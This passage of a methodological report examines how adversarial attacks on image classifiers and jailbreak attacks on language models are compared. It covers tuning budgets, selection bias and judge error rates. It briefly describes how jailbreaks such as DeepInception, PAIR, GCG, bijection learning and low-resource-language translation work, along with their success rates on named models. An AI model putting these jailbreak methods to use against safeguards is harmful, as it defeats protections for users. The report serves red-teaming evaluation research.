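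On the five images from the first section, attack A needed changes of 2, 3, 4, 10 and 12 levels and attack B needed 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8. The smaller changes for each image are 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8, and the largest of these is $\varepsilon_0$, so $\varepsilon_0$ is 8. The area under a curve equals the mean change with anything above 8 counted as 8, which gives 5.0 for A, 6.6 for B and 4.8 for the smaller changes. If the classifier labels all five originals correctly, A's optimality is $3/3.2$, or 94%, and B's is $1.4/3.2$, or 44%. A scores much higher on this measure, even though B succeeds on more images at a limit of eight levels.

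If new attacks really improved on old ones, the newest should come out on top once all of them have the same budget. Sometimes they do:

| Images and measure of change | Older attack | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, number of values changed | FMN (2021): 85.3% | σ-zero (2024): 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sum of changes | EAD (2018): 70.0% | PDPGD (2021): 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance | DDN (2019): 92.9% | FMN (2021): 90.8% |
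| CIFAR-10, largest change | BIM (2016): 94.6% | PDPGD (2021): 90.8% |
| ImageNet, Euclidean distance | BIM (2016): 97.3% | FMN (2021): 97.1% |
| ImageNet, largest change | BIM (2016): 98.0% | PDPGD (2021): 98.2% |

BIM is little more than projected gradient descent without the random start, and it was five years old when PDPGD appeared. With the same budget it beats PDPGD by 3.8 points in one row and comes within 0.2 points in another. The lead of σ-zero is much larger and would probably withstand a good deal of tuning. (Two of the benchmark's leading attacks, σ-zero and DDN, share authors with the benchmark itself. Anyone can check the results, since the code is public, but these are the attacks its authors know best.)

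With the same default settings, an attack can also outperform another on one dataset and do worse on a different one. When the limit applies to the largest change, the original code for APGD scores about 97.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.6% for BIM. On ImageNet it scores 39.1%, while BIM scores 98.0% and another library's version of APGD scores 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues observe that the two versions of APGD use different losses by default, but they did not run an experiment to isolate the cause. Researchers call APGD parameter-free, but that label evidently doesn't cover the choice of loss or the number of restarts.

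Attacks given the same number of passes can take different amounts of time. When ImageNet attacks minimised the sum of changes, APGD scored 98.0% in 1,086 seconds and PDPGD scored 97.3% in 339 seconds. A researcher with a time limit might well prefer PDPGD.

A cap of 2,000 passes also suits some attacks' default settings better than others. The Carlini–Wagner attack normally makes several runs of 10,000 steps, and it was the only attack whose settings Cinà and colleagues changed to fit the cap. Their ranking is a good guide to which implementation works best as shipped at 2,000 passes, but how the attacks would rank after tuning is still unknown.

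None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size, which is consistent with the single-pixel example. But the attacks differ in many other ways too, so the benchmark doesn't show that their step-size schedules are why they rank highly.

### Transfer attacks and the choice of surrogate

Attackers who can't see inside the target model can use a transfer attack. They alter images to fool a surrogate, which is a model of their own, and hope the target will make the same mistakes. The choice of surrogate is therefore one of the attack's settings.

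Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, argue that researchers have tested these attacks under lenient conditions. Much of the work they list used undefended targets and allowed changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value. *RobustBlack* limits changes to 4/255 and uses targets from a public leaderboard of robust models. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, has a success rate of 87.39% on an undefended model but only 2.17% against a defence from 2020.

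The drop comes from the change of target and isn't evidence that LGV was set up badly. But a lead on undefended models may not indicate anything about defended ones. An older attack could trail LGV by 30 points on undefended models and overtake it on defended ones by succeeding on 3% of images.

Changing the surrogate is closer to tuning. BASES is an attack that combines several surrogates and adjusts their weights according to the target's outputs. Against the most robust targets, it succeeded on 1.26% of images, and on 12.55% after Djilani and colleagues gave it robust models as surrogates. That is a gain of 11.3 points, compared with an average of 6.49 across all attacks and targets. The benefit therefore differs between attacks, and a ranking made with ordinary surrogates may not hold with robust ones.

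### How DeepInception and rewriting changed places

Among language-model attacks, the clearest reversal comes from an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. They ran two attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, using 50 requests from AdvBench. DeepInception sets each request inside a science-fiction story. The other attack, which they call rewriting, repeatedly rephrases a request in response to the model's refusals. A language model judged the results, following published scoring instructions.

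In the main benchmark, DeepInception got one response per request. Rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, for a maximum of 25 responses. In a second experiment, both attacks could draw at most five:

| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | One response: 32% | Five searches, up to 25 responses: 64% |
| Revised settings | Five responses: 66% | One search, up to five responses: 16% |

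Rewriting went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50. Each gap is more than three standard errors by the unpaired formula, so chance alone probably doesn't explain either one. However, Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs and do not claim statistical significance.

They also point out that the second experiment changed more than the number of responses. Rewriting went from five searches to one, losing four starting points, and each revision depends on what came before. If every search had an independent 16% chance of success on every request, five searches would succeed on $1-0.84^5$, or 58%, of requests. That is close to the 64% that rewriting achieved with five searches. The calculation is rough because requests differ in difficulty, but it suggests that the number of searches matters far more to rewriting than the number of rounds.

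One comparison between the rows is not affected by the change of structure. DeepInception with five responses succeeded on 33 requests, and rewriting in its original form succeeded on 32. DeepInception roughly matched rewriting with a fifth as many responses from the target, and more tries would hardly have lowered its success rate.

Even this depends on which responses one counts. In the original form of rewriting, the judge chose among only the final responses of the five searches, so it saw five responses from each attack. The two attacks tie on responses judged, but DeepInception is more efficient on responses generated. Neither count includes the extra calls that rewriting makes to the target model for rephrasing and for checking refusals.

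The main benchmark compared eight attacks, and their budgets ranged from one response per request to 25. Nguyen and colleagues say plainly that it does not compare them under equal conditions. Another of their experiments suggests how much this could matter. They sent the same 50 requests to Llama 2-7B without any attack, 100 times each. A single unmodified try had succeeded on none of them, but with 100 tries the success rate was 50%. The best of the eight attacks on that model had reached 30%, with one response per request. (An informal reading of the responses by hand put the figure for 100 tries at about 42%, which is still ahead.)

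For this reason they recommend giving the unmodified request as many tries as the attack gets. On Vicuna, a single unmodified try succeeded on 12 of the 50 requests, while the single-search version of rewriting succeeded on 8. Chance could explain the difference, but there is no evidence that rewriting helps at that budget.

### The case for defaults

After all this, it might seem that nobody should compare attacks at their default settings. There are respectable reasons to do so.

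Anyone can download an attack's code, run it unchanged and get comparable results. Tuning adds decisions about which values to try and when to stop, and a researcher who doesn't know an attack well may make poor ones. Cinà and colleagues say AttackBench benefits from running each attack without adjusting its parameters, because this avoids misconfiguring the attack. An attack's developers presumably picked its defaults with some care and know it better than most people who later tune it.

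Many people also run attacks with default settings. A company that tests its model with a public library, for example, will often keep the library's defaults. For that company, the relevant figure is the 26% optimality of one library's version of APGD, not the 90.9% of the original code.

Tuning can also take a lot of computing time. In Mura and colleagues' tests on a batch of 128 images, tuning one combination took 263 seconds, 35 times as long as running the attack once. That is practical for small images, but for GCG, at the illustrative speed used earlier, 32 trials on 50 requests would take about a month of computing for a single target model.

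Default settings make results reproducible only if everyone has the same defaults, and often they don't. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B in several ways that a careful researcher might have chosen. It succeeded 77% of the time with the conversation format that the model's developer recommends, 85% with the default format of a popular software library, 71% with the model stored at lower numerical precision, and 47% without the system prompt. In a separate test on Llama 2, mishandling one invisible whitespace token cut the success rate by 28%. Differences of this size are larger than the lead many papers claim, so "default settings" means little unless the paper names the code version and format.

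An attack's original settings are worth relying on when the new target and budget resemble the ones its designers had in mind. A researcher can check part of this with little compute by rerunning the attack on a few cases with twice as many steps, and again with a larger step size. If the success rate stays about the same, the attack has probably converged. Tramèr and colleagues' example would have failed this check, since a larger step size alone raised the attack's success rate from 52% to 74%.

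An attacker can change the settings, so the settings users run are weak evidence of which algorithm is stronger, and even weaker evidence of whether a defence works.

Running both attacks at their default settings can also favor the newer one. Its authors often choose its defaults while testing on the models that appear in their paper. The older attack's defaults come from tests on other models and may not suit these. The comparison is fairer on a model that neither attack's authors had when they chose their settings.

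## How can competing attacks be tuned without favouring one?

Researchers may spend months adjusting a new attack, repeatedly changing the loss or step size and looking at the failures, then download the older attacks and run each of them once. This can make the comparison unfair even if nobody intends it, and readers can't spot the problem because the months of adjustment don't appear in any table.

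Researchers in other parts of machine learning met the same problem earlier, and most of the rules for handling it come from them. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, estimated how much tuning lay behind the results of a 2018 paper, which had compared its own new language-processing model with three others. They reran all four with randomly chosen hyperparameters and worked out how many random choices it takes before the best one can be expected to match the published score. The simplest baseline needed two, and the new model needed 20. With a large budget every model improved substantially on its published score, and the leader changed with the budget. (The estimate depends on search ranges that Dodge and colleagues had to pick themselves, because the original paper didn't report any.)

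They also explain how to interpret comparisons with unequal tuning. If a lightly tuned method beats a heavily tuned one, tuning the winner more won't change the result. If the heavily tuned method wins, its lead may come from the algorithm, the tuning or both. The second case usually applies to papers that introduce an attack.

### What counts as an equal tuning budget?

A tuning budget limits the resources a researcher can use to choose an attack's settings. It is separate from the attack budget, which limits the resources the attack can use on each test case. Researchers can give every attack the same tuning budget, but the result depends on whether they count trials, count computation or fix the search space.

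Giving each attack the same number of tuning trials, say 20, favours attacks with few settings. Suppose a third of the range of each setting works well. If an attack has one setting, 20 random trials will almost certainly include a good value. If it has four and all must be right together, only one combination in 81 is good, and 20 random trials have a 22% chance of including one. Equal trials also favour slow attacks, because their trials use more computation.

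Giving each attack equal computation favours fast attacks instead. In one of Dodge and colleagues' comparisons, training a simple statistical classifier took 1.56 seconds and training a small neural network took 39 seconds, though they ran on different hardware, so the ratio is rough. The network did better when both methods had the same number of trials and that number was about ten or more. But in the time needed for 50 trials of the classifier, the network could complete only two. For attacks the ratio can be much larger. By the FLOP counts given earlier, one 500-step GCG search uses about as much computation as sampling 43,000 responses. An attack that samples 50 responses per request could therefore finish more than 800 trials before GCG finished one.

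An equal search space gives all attacks the same range for each setting, which favours whichever attack has its best values inside that range. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that settings with the same name need not have the same good values, or even the same units, across methods. Mura and colleagues searched the same range of initial step sizes, from 8/255 to 10, for all three of their optimisers. Of the 27 tuned configurations that made the top three on a CIFAR-10 model, five had the smallest step size in the range, so an even smaller one might have done better.

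Choi and colleagues gave each method its own search range. They first searched a wide range, narrowed it, and then checked that the best values lay away from the edges. They admit that nobody can measure the effort that goes into choosing such ranges, because past experience shapes the first guess. That experience can favour an older attack, since people already know which values suit it.

Giving each attack the same amount of computation is the natural choice for a tester who has a fixed amount and wants to know which attack to tune. Giving each the same number of trials is reasonable for comparing the algorithms themselves, if the attacks take about the same computation to run. In both cases, it seems better to search a separate hyperparameter range for each attack, and check whether the best values fall at the edges, than to use one shared range. A paper that reports both trials and computation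 lets readers apply either standard.

### How the search range can decide the winner

Choi and colleagues suggest that the search space may be the single most important factor behind published rankings of optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. They start from the fact that some optimisers are special cases of others. The momentum method adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, so it becomes plain gradient descent when that fraction is zero. Adam divides each step by an estimate of the gradient's size plus a constant, $\epsilon$, and behaves almost exactly like momentum when $\epsilon$ is very large. With perfect tuning, therefore, Adam can't do worse than momentum, and momentum can't do worse than gradient descent.

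A well-known 2017 paper by Wilson and colleagues found Adam worse than gradient descent on every task tested. They tuned the learning rate and its schedule but left $\epsilon$ at its default. Choi and colleagues reproduced the result on an image classifier, but the gap disappeared when they also tuned $\epsilon$ and momentum. In another published comparison, Adam did worse than momentum until wider tuning put it ahead. The best $\epsilon$ varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, so no default could have suited them all.

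Many new attacks add a setting to an older one, and some value of that setting turns the new attack back into the old one. So if the tuned new attack does worse than the old one on the tuning set, the search was too small. A researcher can prevent this by including the default settings in the trials.

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, repeated a version of the Adam experiment and got opposite conclusions from two reasonable search ranges. They stress that statistical significance doesn't prevent this. A significance test can show whether chance could explain the difference between the chosen settings, but not whether another range would have led to other settings.

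They define the problem formally. Let $p$ be a claim such as "A is better than B", let $\mathcal{B}p$ mean that the reader concludes $p$, and let $\Diamond_t$ mean that somebody could reliably bring this about with an expected computing time of at most $t$. A procedure is safe from "hyperparameter deception" if

$$\neg\left(\Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}p \;\wedge\; \Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}\neg p\right)$$

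This means that nobody with that much computing time could use the procedure to support both the claim and its opposite. One procedure that meets the condition runs a long random search, splits the trials into groups and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. The proof assumes a limit on how much the search ranges can differ. The guarantee covers only contradictory conclusions, so a consistent conclusion can still be wrong.

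Cooper and colleagues tried a looser version with 200 random trials per optimiser. They drew small samples of these trials 10,000 times and recorded which conclusion each sample supported. About 79% of the samples went against the claim that gradient descent beats Adam. They would therefore reject the claim if they required 75% agreement, but draw no conclusion if they required 80%. Researchers could do the same for two attacks, and reporting that "A won in 79% of searches" would be much more informative than reporting the result of one search.

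### Why the best of 20 variants looks better than it is

Equal tuning budgets don't make a comparison fair if the researcher picks the settings and reports the results on the same test cases. Suppose an attack has 20 variants, all with a true success rate of 50%, and the researcher runs each on the same 40 cases. The best variant will probably score above 50% by chance, and the researcher will report that score.

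To find out how lucky, treat each score as a draw from a bell curve centred on 50%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/40}$, or 7.9 points. Measure the scores in standard errors from the centre, and suppose for now that they are independent. The chance that all $K$ of them lie below $z$ is $\Phi(z)^K$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that one does. The derivative of this is the density of the highest score, so its average is

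$$E_K=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,K\,\Phi(z)^{K-1}\,\varphi(z)\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. For $K=20$ the integral is 1.87. The best of 20 variants therefore scores on average $50+1.87\times7.9$, or about 65%. With 80 cases the standard error is 5.6 points, and the best variant scores about 60%.

| Variants tried | 40 cases | 80 cases | 400 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
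| 5 | 59% | 57% | 53% |
| 20 | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| 100 | 70% | 64% | 56% |

These figures are too high for variants that share test cases, because an easy set of cases raises all their scores together. If every pair of variants has a correlation of $r$, the excess in the best score is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$, because shared luck can't help one variant beat another. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 variants scores about 60% on 40 cases and 57% on 80.

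The usual name for this error is selection bias. Unlike the other biases in this report, it shrinks as test cases are added, but the risk of a false conclusion does not. Suppose an older attack also has a true rate of 50%, and the researcher runs it once. If all the scores are independent, an unpaired test at the 5% level wrongly favours a single new variant 2.5% of the time, and the best of 20 about 21% of the time. This holds for any number of cases because the excess and the standard error shrink at the same rate. A correction for multiple tests would deal with this, but readers can apply one only if the paper gives the number of variants tried.

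In practice, variants differ in quality, so the gain from tuning is usually part real improvement and part luck. If the true success rates of the 20 variants are spread around 50% with a standard deviation of five points, the best score on 40 cases will average about 67%, while the true rate of the chosen variant will average about 55%. A paper that reports the best score would then show a gain of about 17 points, of which only about five are real.

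### Tune, freeze, then test

The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of cases and measure the result on another:

1. Before the search, write down each attack's search ranges, its tuning budget and the score that will decide between settings.
2. Set aside a tuning set, and keep near-duplicate requests on the same side of the split. Otherwise some of the test cases are not really new.
3. Search for good settings for every attack, including the older ones, with the default as one of the trials.
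4. Freeze the chosen settings, along with the code version and the judge.
5. Run each attack once on the untouched cases, with both its default and its tuned settings. If a bug forces a second run, say so.
6. Report the number of trials, the computation they used, the ranges, the chosen values and both results.

In the example with 20 equally good variants, the winner would still average 65% on the tuning set but only 50% on the new cases.

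Setting requests aside for tuning leaves a smaller test set. A researcher with 100 requests who uses 40 for tuning has 60 left, and the standard error at a 50% success rate rises from 5.0 points to 6.5. The tuning set can be fairly small because it only has to pick good settings, not prove that they are better. If one setting has a true success rate of 60% and another 50%, the better one will score higher on 40 cases about 80% of the time, even if the two sets of results are independent. Detecting the same difference with a significance test at 80% power takes 385 cases per setting. Mistakes are also most likely between settings with similar true rates, where choosing the worse one lowers the success rate least.

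Mura and colleagues followed much of this protocol, including published search ranges and separate test images. Among the top three configurations from tuning, the first-ranked one was best or tied for best on the test images for only five of the nine CIFAR-10 models. This may be partly because they tuned for median perturbation size but tested robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation limit. Still, picking the best of the three after the test reintroduces some of the selection bias.

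Few papers in Dodge and colleagues' survey reported enough about their tuning for readers to check it. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of their best hyperparameter values, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the search ranges. Reporting may have improved since, and the survey didn't cover attack papers.

Another weakness of public test sets is that an attack may already have been tuned on them. If an older attack's developers chose its defaults while looking at AdvBench results, AdvBench is part of that attack's tuning set, whatever later researchers do.

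### Choosing settings for several target models

A researcher who compares attacks on six target models has six chances to select a variant instead of one. If they pick the best of 20 variants on each model's test cases, the attack's score on every model is biased upward. Averaging the six scores reduces the sampling error but not the bias, because the bias is in the same direction each time.

The right tuning procedure depends on what the paper claims. Tuning separately for each model, as Mura and colleagues did, supports a claim about an attacker who can experiment on the target. The requests can still be split in the same way for every model.

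To show that one group of settings works on models it wasn't tuned for, a researcher needs a second split, between models. The researcher leaves out one of the six models, picks the settings with the best average on the other five, and tests them on the sixth, repeating this for each model. Because the settings are chosen again each time, the left-out model never influences the settings tested on it.

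Leave-one-model-out tuning takes less computation than it seems to because all six rounds use the same results. The researcher runs all 20 variants on the tuning requests for each of the six models, which makes 120 runs, and then chooses settings six times, ignoring a different model's results each time. Six final runs on the test requests complete the experiment. If the chosen settings differ between rounds, the result describes the tuning procedure rather than one fixed group of settings.

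Sometimes the researcher also chooses which model to put in the abstract. No way of splitting the requests corrects for the bias this can introduce, so the researcher has to choose before seeing the results or give every model equal prominence in the paper.

### How performance grows with tuning

Instead of fixing one tuning budget, a paper can show the result for every budget up to the one it used. Dodge and colleagues propose a curve of the best score to expect after $n$ random trials. From $N$ completed trials, let $\hat P(V\le v)$ be the share with a score of at most $v$. The estimate is

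$$\hat E_n=\sum_v v\left[\hat P(V\le v)^n-\hat P(V<v)^n\right]$$

The bracketed term is the chance that the best of $n$ trials scores exactly $v$. Suppose five trials of an attack gave success rates of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% on the tuning set. The estimate is then 40%, the mean, for one trial and 48% for two.

In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) show that this estimate tends to be too low, because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn more than once. If two different trials are drawn from the five, the better one averages 50%, but the formula gives 48%. For five trials the formula gives 56%, although the best of the five was 60%. Averaging over sets of different trials removes this bias and requires no extra runs.

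When best score is plotted against the number of tuning trials, the curves for two methods can cross. In Dodge and colleagues' example, a simple classifier leads for up to ten trials and a neural network leads after that. A researcher with time for only five trials would prefer the simple classifier, even though the neural network has the higher best score. For attacks, these curves would show which methods work after a few trials and which need an expert to tune them.

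Curves based on small tuning sets also rise by chance, even when tuning brings no real gain. On 40 independent cases, the curve for the 20 equal variants would climb from 50% to 65%. Two attacks with the same number of trials get roughly the same boost if their trials are equally correlated, but the height of the curve is not a reliable estimate of either attack's success rate.

Hyperparameter search also involves chance. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) ran each of several search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search. On average, final performance varied about as much between searches as between models retrained from new random weights. The choice of training data usually caused more variation. They recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible between repeats, including the search.

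Repeating a hyperparameter search is realistic for attacks on small image classifiers but hardly possible for GCG. Splitting a single random search into several smaller ones takes less compute, and works because the trials are interchangeable. For example, a researcher can divide forty trials into four searches of ten and run the best settings from each on the test set. The experiments on repeated searches concerned training, so attacks may be more or less sensitive to the luck of the search.

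### Reporting every setting

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should report an attack's success rates over the whole range of settings they tried, not only at its best settings. They ran two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. For PAIR, they combined three system prompts for the attacking model with one, two or three rounds of rewriting, for nine configurations. The other attack, bijection learning, teaches the target model a letter code through examples and sends the request in that code. They combined six levels of encoding with six numbers of examples, for 36 configurations.

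They propose two measures. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) is the gap between the best and the mean success rate, divided by the best:

$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best}-\text{mean}}{\text{best}}$$

It is zero if all configurations do equally well and close to one if only a few work. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeds.

| Attack and target | Worst | Mean | Best | VSM | Union coverage |
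|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 17% | 39.7% | 69% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 28% | 51.6% | 75% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 0% | 15.9% | 81% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 7.1% | 52% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 2.7% | 17% | 0.84 | 43% |

(For PAIR, the coverage is for the three prompts at three rounds.)

On Mistral-7B, the best configuration of bijection learning succeeds five times as often as the average one. Maple and colleagues give the example of two attacks with best rates of 80% and 50%, and VSMs of 0.8 and 0.2. Their mean rates are 16% and 40%, so the attack with the higher best rate has the lower mean rate.

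The mean depends on which configurations the evaluator includes. PAIR's nine configurations mix three attack budgets, since more rounds give the attack more tries. If only the three-round configurations count, the VSM on Mistral-7B falls from 0.43 to 0.14. The choice matters even more for bijection learning. By the paper's own definition, the encoding level with the highest success rates leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the request isn't encoded. Those six configurations average a 66% success rate on Mistral-7B, with a VSM of 0.19. The 30 configurations that do change letters average 6%, and the best reaches 28%. Whether bijection learning "achieves 81%" depends on whether an unencoded request counts as a variant of it or as a baseline.

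Union coverage has a different weakness, which is that it gives the attacker 36 tries per request for bijection learning, while the best configuration gets only one. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a similar comparison, between the best of 392 tries and a single try, and liken it to comparing two-year survival in one group of patients with three-year survival in another. A fairer control would also give the best configuration 36 tries. Maple and colleagues generated one response per request and configuration, so their data can't show how much of the benefit comes from varying the configuration rather than from repeated tries.

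Their more basic proposal, to publish every configuration with its success rate, is sounder than either measure. The reanalysis above is possible only because they did so themselves. It also takes little extra work, since anyone who reports a best configuration has already run the others. Publishing the outcome on each request as well would let readers compute the coverage of any subset.

### Worst case or default?

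Maple and colleagues consider the objection that the best configuration should be reported because attackers will use it. They accept that its result is meaningful but want the other figures reported alongside it. The weight each figure deserves depends on whether the claim is about a target model or an attack.

A claim that a target is safe should be tested against the worst case for the target. Attackers can tune, switch methods and try again, so the evaluator should do the same and count every request that any attempt breaks. Selection bias is less of a concern here because trying all 36 configurations is itself an attack, and its success rate on a random sample of requests can be measured without choosing a winner. However, the paper must state the number of tries, and the judge must be very reliable. Nguyen and colleagues warn that selecting among many responses can amplify false positives.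 If a judge wrongly reports success on 1% of failed responses, and its errors are independent, a request on which all 36 attempts fail still has a 30% chance of being counted as broken.

The worst case across settings is a poor basis for a claim about an attack method, because it favours the attack whose settings were searched longest. Default results suit readers who will run the code unchanged. An average over a stated range of settings is useful to readers facing an unfamiliar target they can't experiment on first. Neither shows how well an attack can perform, because measuring that requires giving each attack the same tuning budget and testing on cases not used for tuning.

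Suppose attack A succeeds on 45% of new cases at its default settings and on 60% after tuning, while attack B goes from 55% to 57% with the same tuning budget. Ignoring sampling error, B is the better choice for someone who won't tune the attack, and A is better for someone who has time to. The target's developer can't claim that attacks succeed less than 60% of the time, and running both attacks would probably give a higher success rate.

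## Which errors remain however large the test set is?

Suppose an attack would succeed on 60% of requests with a well-chosen step size, but a researcher uses a poor one that lowers its true success rate to 50%. The result then underestimates the algorithm's strength by ten percentage points on average. If the attack succeeds on 25 of 50 requests, Wilson's interval is 37% to 63%, which includes 60%. If it succeeds on 2,500 of 5,000, the interval is 48.6% to 51.4%. Over many repeats of the experiment, the interval would include 60% about two-thirds of the time with 50 requests and practically never with 5,000.

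Bias and sampling error combine as

$$\text{typical error}=\sqrt{\text{bias}^2+\mathrm{SE}^2}$$

This gives 12.2 points for 50 requests and 10.0 for 5,000, so a hundred times as much computing removes about two points of error.

More test cases can even make a comparison worse. Suppose a rival attack has a true rate of 55%, which makes it the weaker algorithm. The chance that it wrongly comes out significantly better in an unpaired test is about 7% with 50 requests per attack and 99.9% with 5,000.

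### How judge errors change a success rate

A judge's mistakes also bias the measured rate. Let $\alpha$ be the share of responses that really succeed. Let $f$ be the false-positive rate, the share of failed responses that the judge counts as successes, and $g$ the false-negative rate, the share of successful responses that it counts as failures. The judge recognises a share $1-g$ of the real successes and adds a share $f$ of the failures, so on average

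$$\text{measured rate}=\alpha(1-g)+(1-\alpha)f$$

With $f=10\%$ and $g=20\%$, a true rate of 5% is measured as 13.5% and a true rate of 80% as 66%, so the judge's errors make weak attacks look stronger than they are and strong attacks look weaker.

If the judge has the same error rates on two attacks, the measured difference between them is

$$(1-f-g)(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)$$

A true lead of 20 points then shows up as 14. The order stays right as long as $f+g$ is below 1.

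If error rates differ between two attacks, the measured rates can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose attack A has a true success rate of 50%, and $f$ is 5% and $g$ is 20% for its responses. Its measured rate is 42.5%. Attack B has a true success rate of 40%, but it tends to produce replies that look like compliance, so $f$ is 25% and $g$ is 10%. Its measured rate is 51%.

Checking that the judge is equally accurate on both attacks doesn't rule this out. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two target models, each with a true success rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. By the formula above, the judge misses 24% of successes and wrongly accepts 16% of failures on the first model, and misses 10% and wrongly accepts 30% on the second.

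A researcher who knows $f$ and $g$ can solve for the true rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{measured rate}-f}{1-f-g}$$

The standard error grows too, because it is divided by the same $1-f-g$. The researcher has to estimate the error rates separately for each attack, using responses that people have labelled. If the judge is wrong about 5 of 50 failed responses, Wilson's interval for $f$ is 4% to 21%. Only labelling more responses can narrow that interval, however many requests the researcher attacks.

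### False positives over many tries

When any of $K$ responses can count as a success, the judge gets $K$ chances to make a false positive. If all $K$ responses fail and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that it wrongly counts the request as broken is

$$1-(1-f)^K$$

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six judges with human labels on two datasets. The best judge had false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%, which are realistic values for $f$.

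| False-positive rate per response | 5 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 18% | 86% | 98% |
| 5.8% | 26% | 95% | over 99% |

A judge's false positives favour attacks that try many times. Suppose attack A gets one try per request and really succeeds on 40% of requests, while attack B gets 50 tries and really succeeds on 20%. If the judge has a false-positive rate of 1% per try and no false negatives, A's measured success rate is about 41% and B's is about 52%, because the judge wrongly counts 39% of the requests on which B failed as successes.

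The table probably overstates the problem, because a judge's mistakes are not independent. If the judge always misreads responses to 6% of requests and never misreads the others, the rate of false successes stays at 6% however many tries are made. The real rate is presumably between 6% and the table's figure.

If the judge's errors are independent across tries, keeping the chance of a false success below 5% over 100 tries requires a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. To confirm a rate that low, someone would have to check about 5,800 failed responses and find no mistakes. Reading the responses that the judge flagged is much less work, and Beyer and colleagues recommend it particularly for attacks with many tries. If the attack stops at the first flagged response, 100 requests give at most 100 responses to read.

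### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks with three different judges. The first, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The third is a language model that follows published instructions for scoring how specific and convincing a response is. The table pools 50 requests on each of three target models, so every percentage is out of 150.

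| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context examples | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

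The low-resource-language attack translates each request into languages for which models have little training text. It ranks first under keyword matching and last under the language-model judge. Without the in-context attack, the judge's ranking is almost exactly the reverse of the keyword ranking. Testing more requests would not make the two scoring methods agree.

It is fairly clear why keyword matching fails here. Nguyen and colleagues read one selected response from Vicuna for each of the 50 requests, and 31 of the responses only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help with the request either.

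It is less clear which of the other two judges is more accurate. DeepInception succeeds 0% of the time according to the classifier and 37% according to the language model, but the low-resource-language attack does far better with the classifier, so neither judge is simply stricter. The study didn't check the language-model judge against human labels, and the same model also writes the prompts for the persuasion attack, the one it ranks first. The judges also differ in how they choose among several responses to a request, so the columns compare whole scoring procedures.

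### How large are judge errors in practice?

Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges, from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, on their 5,269,564 responses. StrongREJECT's judge consistently gave lower success rates, as expected from its stricter definition of success. The difference varied by up to 25% for specific attacks and up to 24% across models, so the choice of judge could change rankings. With this many responses, chance can't plausibly explain such large gaps.

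That comparison had no human labels. Beyer and colleagues argue that when two judges disagree, at least one must also disagree with the human ground truth. Nguyen and colleagues point out that both judges may be right by their own definitions of success. The two claims are compatible because at least one judge is wrong under whichever single definition a paper uses.

A difference that is significant under an automated judge may not be significant when humans label the responses. In the comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet described earlier, an automated judge rated o1's responses safe for 87.5% of StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests and Claude's for 78.9%, a difference with a p-value of 0.004. OpenAI's paper also reported a human check, which gave 92% for o1 and 90% for Claude. Beyer and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.38 for that difference. Compared with the human check, the judge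 understated Claude's safety by 11 points and o1's by less than 5. With ten times as many requests and the same rates, the difference under the judge would have been over nine standard errors, but still about four times the difference in the human check.

The human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the most pessimistic results. It used five attacks, four target models and 100 HarmBench requests. Of the 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged as harmful, people rated only 1,437 as harmful. Four other judges then scored a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, and their average accuracy was close to 50%.

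One of these four, the HarmBench judge, was 45% accurate on one target model's responses to unmodified requests and 58% accurate on another's. Mu measured 88.3% accuracy for the same judge on a different set of 400 responses, and 89.5% for a version of the StrongREJECT judge.

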